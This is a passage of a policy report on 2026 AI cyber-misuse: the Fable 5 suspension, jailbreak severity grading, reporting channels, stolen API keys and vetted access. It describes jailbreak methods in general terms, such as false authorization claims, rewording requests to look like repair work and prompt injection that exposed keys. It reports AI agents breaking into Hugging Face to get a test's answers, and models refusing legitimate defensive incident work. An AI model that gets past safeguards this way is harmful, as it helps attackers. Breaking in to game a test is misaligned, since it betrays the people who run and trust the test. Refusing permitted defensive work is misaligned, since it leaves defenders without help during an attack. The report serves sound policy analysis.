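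In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers have tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI would be an odd source for the case against Fable 5, but only Anthropic has reported this opinion, and it doesn't say whether the researchers had formed it by June 12.

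The order's legal basis was uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. It was also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model, since the user receives answers but not the weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on enough of those answers. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* by Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, presents the government's case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a leading AI model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

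### Anthropic's objection and the protest

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one of them would set a standard under which the leading companies could release almost nothing new. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still sold both models, which supports Anthropic's argument.

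Anthropic had never promised that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak. It planned to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the people who used them. To do this, it had begun keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, a policy that business customers disliked. The company also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

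Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and colleagues published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, and its *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. In the second article, Stamos warns of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research."

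The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks, but argued that they are "not uniquely good" at it. They said GPT-5.5, recent Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi K2.7 could all review code in a similar way, so taking the best tools away from defenders would do little to slow attackers.

Moussouris also signed the letter. She had read the Amazon report, and Anthropic's later tests fit her description. She noted that her colleagues had not read it, so their signatures are good evidence that defenders value such models but add little to what is known about the jailbreak. She believed that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour, because the prompts worked by asking for defensive help, and that any attempt would make the model worse at repairing code.

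Her involvement may have made the dispute worse. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and resented that Anthropic had consulted her. Others suspected that the order was political. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk in February. Sacks denied any connection.

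### How the models came back

The government eased the controls in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to approved organizations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, but only to users the government had approved. Fable 5's return was harder to settle because its safeguards had to work against anyone in the world who opened an account.

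That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about the model's cyber safeguards. This request weakens the theory that officials were concerned only about Anthropic. But OpenAI received it before launch and could plan a gradual release, while Anthropic received an order three days after launch and had to cut off existing customers.

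Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases and report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls but did not define what would justify it. Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments could agree on which jailbreaks require urgent action.

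### The new classifier and the safety margin

The main technical change was the new classifier. It stops the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would stop a new technique. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

As before, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this is because Opus 4.8 lacks the ability to carry out the most dangerous requests. But it could carry out the one in the Amazon report, so a user who triggers the new classifier with that request may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervene. The government had objected to Fable 5 giving this help, and the fix prevents that, but it probably makes little difference to an attacker.

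The fix also causes more false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. A classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and the provider blocks every request at or above a threshold. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,900 are harmless and 100 are harmful. Harmful requests usually score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
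|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 40 | 300 | 95 | 5 |
| 20 | 900 | 99 | 1 |

Suppose requests scoring above 60 look ambiguous or dangerous. A provider that blocks from 40 upwards has a safety margin of 20 points, which stops ten more harmful requests and blocks 200 more harmless ones, or 20 for each harmful request stopped. Doubling the margin by lowering the threshold to 20 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 600 harmless ones, or 150 for each one stopped. Anthropic set an unusually large margin for Fable 5, accepting this kind of worsening trade-off in order to release the model at all.

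The margin also protects against jailbreaks. If rewording a request lowers its score by 25 points, a harmful request that would have scored 75 scores 50, which gets it past a threshold of 60 but not one of 40. A request that would have scored 30 scores 5 and gets past all three thresholds, but it was probably harmless. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this second category.

Retraining a classifier, unlike lowering its threshold, changes the scores it gives. Anthropic could train the new classifier to give high scores to requests like those in the Amazon report and leave most other scores unchanged. But those requests had worked because they looked like ordinary repair work, so some real repair work will score higher too. That would explain the extra false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic hasn't published how many there are.

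Moussouris was thus wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but right that blocking it would hinder legitimate users. The effect depends on their work. For most programmers, getting an answer from Opus 4.8 instead is a small inconvenience. It matters more to someone repairing a difficult flaw, who may need Fable 5's greater ability but gets a weaker model because the work concerns security.

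### When defenders are blocked

In July, investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, faced a more serious version of this problem. An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend and collected passwords and access keys. The investigators wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 of its actions.

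According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code to analyze the log. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work," according to Fortune (2026). Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus was little help because Opus also refused.

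The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. The model let them finish in hours what would usually take days. Running it themselves also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords mentioned in it, inside their company.

The case shows that over-blocking can hurt defenders when they urgently need help. An investigator needs to know quickly which passwords an intruder has stolen, while somebody who is denied help with an ordinary bug can try again tomorrow. The case doesn't show how much harm the new classifier did, because a log full of attack commands might well have triggered the original one too, and Hugging Face doesn't report how many requests each model refused.

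At first, Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the attack. The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They had broken in to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical. He told Forlini that commercial models are dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may flag the user's account or refuse to examine malicious code. Delangue has an interest in this conclusion because his company's business depends on open models, but his team's experience supports it.

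Sacks also commented on the case, writing that the guardrails had impaired defensive security and that there was no reason to restrict American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." Anthropic could have made the same argument about Fable 5 in June, when Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit.

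## Grading and reporting jailbreaks

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was, and the industry had no common standard to settle it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the standard it was developing with other companies, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. But a company can only grade the jailbreaks it hears about, and researchers who find them often have no good way to report them.

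### Four axes and five levels

A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The table combines Anthropic's draft with the outline it had published on June 30.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
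| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. Capability gain concerns hacking skill and depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows the field. If a model reports fifty flaws and only two are real, the score falls because an attacker needs expertise to pick out the two. Ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes an experienced prompter a week to reproduce scores low on this measure, even if it then yields an exploit that no other tool could write.

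The grader adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the draft's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database, rates CJS-0 because it comes from common tutorials.

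If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, graders may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. The rule against lowering the level makes it harder for a company to play down its own failures, although a company that does its own grading can still choose low scores on the axes.

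### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a logging program used in a huge number of Java applications. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers. Anthropic's draft describes a hypothetical jailbreak that makes a model find this flaw, set first in December 2021 and then today.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in 2021, so the capability gain is large and the grader moves on to the other axes. A technique that finds only this flaw scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But the grader could then raise the level, because Log4Shell was a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

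Today, the same jailbreak produces the same output, but the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Only the tools available elsewhere have changed, but the capability gain is zero, so scoring stops at CJS-0.

The technique in the Amazon report would probably also score at or near zero, since eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had used that comparison to defend itself in June, and the first axis effectively turns its defense into a rule, so outsiders have good reason to examine the axis closely. Still, comparing a jailbreak with what attackers already have makes sense, because blocking one source of help achieves little when many others remain.

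The comparison can change quickly. In June, the Amazon researchers needed a workaround because Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems. Less than three months later, in September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's system card, it allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so part of what the researchers did no longer requires a jailbreak.

### Old models and unskilled attackers

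A jailbreak of an old model can become less severe without anyone fixing it. Suppose a jailbreak of Opus 4.6 unlocked an ability in February 2026 that no public tool had. By the end of the year, newer models and free software might offer the same ability, and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0. The provider would have little reason to spend time on it, even if it still sold the old model.

Comparing a jailbreak with the alternatives attackers already have is sensible for one jailbreak at a time, but it can hide a problem that several models share. If eight models can all write a certain exploit, a jailbreak that unlocks it on any one of them offers no capability gain, because an attacker could use the other seven. Fixing one model would achieve little, and none of the eight scores would show that fixing all eight might achieve a lot. The benefit of fixing all eight also depends on whether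 an open-weight model can do the same work, since no provider can withdraw the copies people have downloaded. A grader could check which alternatives would remain if every provider improved its safeguards, but the draft doesn't require this.

The scale may also undercount help to unskilled attackers. Anthropic's description of capability gain emphasizes abilities useful to experts "and not only novices." A model that exploits publicly known flaws gives an expert little, because free tools can already do that, but it may help a novice a great deal. The attacker who broke into 14 companies left almost all of the hacking to Claude. He could have downloaded scanners and exploit programs, but he probably couldn't have used them nearly as well by himself.

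His score would depend on whether a tool counts as available to anyone who can download it or only to people who know how to use it. Under the first definition, his jailbreak gave him almost nothing new, and scoring might stop at zero. Under the second, he gained something, and the other three axes count too. His false claim of authorization would score high on all three because it worked for many tasks, took little effort and was a widely known trick. A one-point disagreement over capability gain could therefore move his score from the lowest level to one of the higher ones.

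According to Mitchell's summary, a jailbreak can also be severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs, which supports counting the novice's gain. This is in some tension with the emphasis on experts, and graders at different companies could easily resolve it differently.

There are good reasons to give expert-level help more weight, because the most damaging attacks usually require it and a provider that treated all help to beginners as urgent would soon block much ordinary security work. But beginners far outnumber experts, and in the 2026 session logs beginners did real damage with old flaws. The Log4Shell example also covers only finding the flaw, which a beginner can do with a scanner. A jailbroken coding agent might break into the vulnerable server for them. Graders should probably score help with finding a flaw separately from help with exploiting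 it.

### How software flaws are scored

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a precedent, has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes a similar scale for jailbreaks but warns that organizations have often misused CVSS. The score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected machine. US federal agencies nevertheless based their repair deadlines on it for years, until CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, replaced those rules with a broader decision framework.

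A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help an organization reduce its risk as much as CVSS does, but with one-eighth of the repair work.

The CJS scale partly avoids the weakness of CVSS because two of its axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, affect how likely an attack is. But neither axis measures whether attacks are happening. AI providers can find this out more easily than most software makers because attackers' requests pass through their servers. Anthropic does take ongoing attacks into account in its plan for the most severe jailbreaks. For example, if attackers were using one to devastate power grids or banks, the company would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

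Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the scale ignores where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. This matters a lot when an attacker manipulates someone else's AI system, but less when criminals use their own coding agents, which they can connect to whatever tools they like. For them, it is more important that a jailbreak keeps working through a long series of actions.

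### Why a jailbreak is harder to patch

A developer can usually fix a software flaw by changing the faulty lines of code, checking that the program still works and releasing a patch. If the patch is good, the old exploit stops working on every machine that installs it. A jailbroken model has no faulty line to change, and people can word the same request in countless ways.

Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Some prompts will therefore always succeed, but in practice it matters more how hard they are to find. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that one of Anthropic's defenses withstood 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, a result reported in January 2026. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute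 developed a stronger automated attack that needs no access to a model's internal workings. An unchanged defense can therefore become weaker as attackers' methods improve.

Fixes for jailbreaks are also less precise than software patches. The classifier that blocks the Amazon technique, for example, interrupts harmless coding work too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a rare measurement of how much such safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cyber safeguards, although the affected tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap reflects the combined effect of all those safeguards, so fixing a single jailbreak probably reduces performance by less.

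Blocking a request doesn't always stop an attack. paddo reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If this also holds for jailbreaks, a provider has to test the fallback as carefully as the main model.

AI providers have one clear advantage over software makers, because a new classifier can cover every user of a model at once, while a software patch protects only the people who install it. But people who want to misuse a model also choose which version to run, and unlike software owners, they have an interest in choosing an unsafe one.

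### Rival scales and adoption

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic published its outline. "Universality" distinguishes jailbreaks that work within one field from those that work across several. "Depth" is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long agent task. Anthropic's scale doesn't score depth separately. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, and "diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The most important difference from Anthropic's outline is that CNAS wants the government to do the grading, through CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA).

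The security company 0DIN already scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The score depends on how many models and vendors a technique affects, how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is (0DIN, *Jailbreak Evaluation*). The underlying tests measure how much prohibited content a model produces (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*).

A jailbreak technique that works on many companies' models scores higher with 0DIN because it affects more products. On Anthropic's CJS scale, working on many models could lower the technique's capability gain, since an attacker who loses access to one model can turn to another. 0DIN's approach is more useful for finding weaknesses that the whole industry shares, and Anthropic's is more useful for estimating how much one company would achieve by fixing its own model.

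Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organization to own the standard, since AI companies have an interest in the grades. It suggests OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that project, but the concern is reasonable. If each company and regulator used a different scale, an outsider would learn very little from a "high" rating.

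Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a revised CJS scale since July, and no other company appears to have formally adopted the scale. Anthropic may be using the levels. Its September system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and "Critical" is the scale's top level, but that sentence in the card doesn't mention the scale.

### Few places to report

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued that the system for reporting jailbreaks was broken. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They found that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme.

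SpaceXAI asked people to report problems with its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply.

Google excludes jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could flag a bad response but not describe the method behind it. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, since some defenses can block whole classes of jailbreaks. Google is right that jailbreaks rarely have a neat fix, but Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in about two weeks. Even if a fix takes much longer, a company can't start on it until someone explains the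 problem.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also offers a form for universal biological jailbreaks on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, but promises neither payment nor a reply there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate slightly when they write that anyone outside programmes like the bounty has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak of this kind.

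Anthropic opened a much freer programme for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 shutdown. Anyone can submit a report without a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise this programme and suspect that government pressure explains the difference. But it pays nothing, and at first it covered only Fable 5. A cyber jailbreak that worked only on Opus 4.6 would not have been covered, even though most of the misuse Anthropic has documented involved its less protected models.

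### Secrecy and self-grading

Companies have a legitimate reason to require some secrecy, since criminals could use a jailbreak that becomes public before a fix is ready. Software security researchers traditionally kept a flaw quiet for a few months before publishing it, and could warn other affected companies during that time. The agreement for Anthropic's biology programme has no such time limit. It bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreement also covers all findings.

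These terms make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* recommends sending a separate report to each affected AI service. The secrecy agreement therefore appears to restrict such warnings for some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, even though Anthropic encourages them for other flaws.

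Secrecy could also lower a jailbreak's CJS rating, because a technique gets zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is reasonable while the company prepares a fix. But other people may find the same technique independently, and a low rating gives the company less reason to hurry.

Companies also grade jailbreak reports themselves. Anthropic uses an internal rubric for its biology bounty and pays according to its "sole criteria and discretion." Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so they have an incentive to rate successful jailbreaks as minor. In Gleave's experience, they listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. Fear of lawsuits may make matters worse, since a record that a company knew about a jailbreak could help someone prove negligence.

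The CJS scale would improve this by making the criteria public. An outsider could then challenge a score, such as a capability gain of zero, by showing that no other tool produces the same result. But the company would still make the final decision unless someone independent could overrule it.

### The proposed clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their secrecy agreements right away. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

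One medium-term proposal is an independent clearing house. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, to the clearing house, which would verify the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak by a common standard and ask outside specialists to confirm that the output was dangerous. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and set a deadline for fixing the problem. Afterwards, the researcher could publish the findings and receive a reward funded by the participating companies. The clearing house would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

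The proposal follows the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released an early version for AI, called FLARE-AI. This open-source tool sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

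CNAS would give much of the same work to CAISI and the NSA. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it on models across the industry and decide when to make it public. These tests could quickly show which older models were also vulnerable. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so some researchers might doubt that it would always want a jailbreak fixed.

Under either plan, someone has to decide when publication is safe, and older models make that difficult. Publishing a technique as soon as the newest model can resist it would still expose the older ones. A clearing house would need to wait until providers had protected or retired all the affected models, which could take much longer than the few months usual for software. Waiting wouldn't help with open-weight models, since the copies in circulation would stay vulnerable. For those models, it may be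 best to publish a general description and keep the working prompt secret.

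## Stolen keys, vetted users and downloadable models

Besides making its models harder to jailbreak, a provider can try to control who uses them. It can close attackers' accounts and reserve less restricted models for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Both methods depend on knowing who is sending the requests. An attacker with a stolen API key appears to be the key's owner, and an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the provider.

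### Attacks on other people's keys

A provider can tell from an API key which customer to bill, but not who is using the key. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who spent a month in the spring attacking European political parties, media organizations and think tanks using only stolen keys. A program searched public software packages for keys their owners had left inside by mistake and tested them. It then rotated the hacktivist's requests among the working keys, and the attack traffic blended in with the owners' own.

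This one hacktivist targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, with information on people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined the data with older leaks in a dark-web search engine for looking up people connected with the targeted political movement.

Other attackers found keys while stealing from companies. Anthropic suspects several of them of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They used one victim's key for about three weeks, and the victim paid for the usage. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. One of them also worked on a website that sold stolen payment cards.

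A Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking platforms began attacking AI companies. It used prompt injection to make one company's automated testing system reveal its keys, which gave access to several providers' models. The attackers switched to these keys automatically and tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. They tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. All of them failed, but the attackers still had stolen keys to models already on the market.

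Stolen access is also bought and sold. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, but its customers' requests went to a different model. The software those customers had installed stole their Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers. Another operation distributed malware disguised as Claude Code and similar programs. When a victim replaced a stolen login, the malware collected the new one.

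Evidence of this trade also comes from outside Anthropic. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, and many were attempts to find usable models or test stolen keys. The operators of one attack agent sent the decoy their full instructions for the model, which were to break into systems and steal data for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so they show what the attackers intended but not whether the attack would have worked.

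### Why a ban does little

When a provider bans an attacker's own account, the attacker at least has to open a new one. But a stolen key belongs to a customer who has done nothing wrong, and closing that customer's account could shut down the products they have built on the model. It makes more sense to cancel the key and warn its owner, but either way the attacker can carry on with another stolen key.

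If a provider cancels one stolen key a day, an attacker with 20 working keys can continue for 20 days without stealing more, and indefinitely if the search program finds at least one new key a day. Replacement keys can also be cheap to buy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* reports that a hacker said he had bought a Claude key on Telegram for $4. At Anthropic's own prices, $4 isn't enough to send a million tokens to Opus 4.6.

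Cancelling a key also achieves little if the thief is still inside the customer's systems. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new keys and logins in their victims' accounts to keep their access after the victims replaced the old ones.

Other safeguards still work against a thief. Safety training and classifiers respond to the request, whoever sends it, so a thief using an ordinary customer's key faces the same refusals as the customer. Account monitoring can detect malicious requests on an honest customer's account, but it has to separate them from the customer's normal work.

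### How Anthropic scores risk

Anthropic uses the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100, to rank the misuse it finds. Guru and colleagues explain that the score combines how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage the activity caused or could cause.

The score adds these signals, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. As an invented example, suppose each signal runs from 0 to 10, and a user with clear criminal intent gets working malware from Claude but has no known victim. The signals might be 8, 9 and 0. Multiplying them gives zero, while adding them gives 17 out of 30, or about 57 on a scale of 100. Anthropic wants to notice such a person before the malware reaches anyone. The drawback is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

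Guru and colleagues applied ARiES to the 832 accounts in their study, all of which Anthropic had already banned. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the study year to 56 percent in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyze, and these accounts may not be typical of all misuse.

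An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Scores also differed little between people who used the chat app, the API and Claude Code. The tasks they gave Claude predicted the score better. Those who used it to move from machine to machine inside a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Anthropic has used these findings to decide which behaviour its classifiers should look for. That helps against stolen keys, because a request to move through a network is suspicious from any account. A score for a whole operation is harder to calculate when the attacker rotates keys, because each account contains only a few pieces of the attack and investigators have to work out that they belong together.

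### Who can get Mythos 5.2

A provider that can't reliably exclude attackers can still limit its least restricted models to people it has checked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the model is available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes. Cyber defenders apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which originally covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic announced the program's extension to Mythos in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The table shows the program's three tiers, as Anthropic's help page describes them.

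| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

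All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, but its safeguards vary by tier. In early June, only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5. Now an independent researcher or bug bounty hunter with a paid Claude subscription can apply to use its successor.

An individual applicant must provide a government-issued photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must provide its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, it also needs evidence of real offensive work. A testing firm can use a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers and provide a reference or redacted document from a recent job.

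These checks show who the applicant is and what they usually do, but not who owns the system in a particular request. In-house red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest team could lie. Vetting still makes lying riskier, because Anthropic knows who the user is and, with some exceptions, keeps their data so it can investigate later. Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

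A real record in security doesn't rule out crime either. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Someone like that might pass an identity check and point to genuine work.

Vetted customers also attract thieves because their keys give access to models with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's threat report, some groups have already tried to reach restricted models through vetted-access programmes. The company therefore limits how long a stolen key stays useful. In Defense Access, keys must expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, customers in that tier must replace static keys with a system in which a program proves its identity and receives a temporary credential. Organizations that use the API in the two higher tiers must already turn keys off.

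These rules soon make a key accidentally left in public code useless. They protect less against an intruder who is still inside the customer's network and may be able to request new credentials, as the customer's own programs do.

### OpenAI's programme and the people left out

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analyzing malware, and Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Red includes the specialized model GPT-5.6 Cyber. Organizations can seek separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

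Individuals can apply only for Blue, which doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. They have to choose between a new model with standard safeguards and an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol, that refuses less. Anthropic is more generous to individuals, offering them Mythos 5.2.

For trusted cyber access, OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device for signing in, so a stolen password isn't enough to get into the account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants must pass a government ID check. For GPT-6 Cyber, the API accepts requests only from approved network addresses, which makes a stolen API key much less useful elsewhere.

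Both programmes exclude some people who have good reasons to apply. A freelance penetration tester can't apply as an individual for either company's offensive tier. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or give details of why it failed, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. The company has also removed some individuals' access because of a technical fault in its verification process and asked them to reapply.

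Even a fast review may be too slow in an emergency. Defense Access covers the kind of work that Hugging Face's investigators needed to do in July, but a company that applied after discovering a break-in would wait about two days for an answer. The investigators finished their whole analysis in hours. Approval doesn't guarantee help either. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work, as they did during the MobileCybench research, even though the researchers had been approved.

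Vetting also doesn't affect attackers who are satisfied with an ordinary model, because they don't have to apply for anything. An applicant Anthropic rejects can still use the models it sells to everyone. The vetting programmes only control access to additional abilities and looser safeguards.

### Removing refusals from a downloaded model

Access programmes cannot restrict an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can also remove its safety training. A language model learns how to program and how programs fail during its main training. Safety training comes afterwards and makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, but it leaves most of that knowledge in place.

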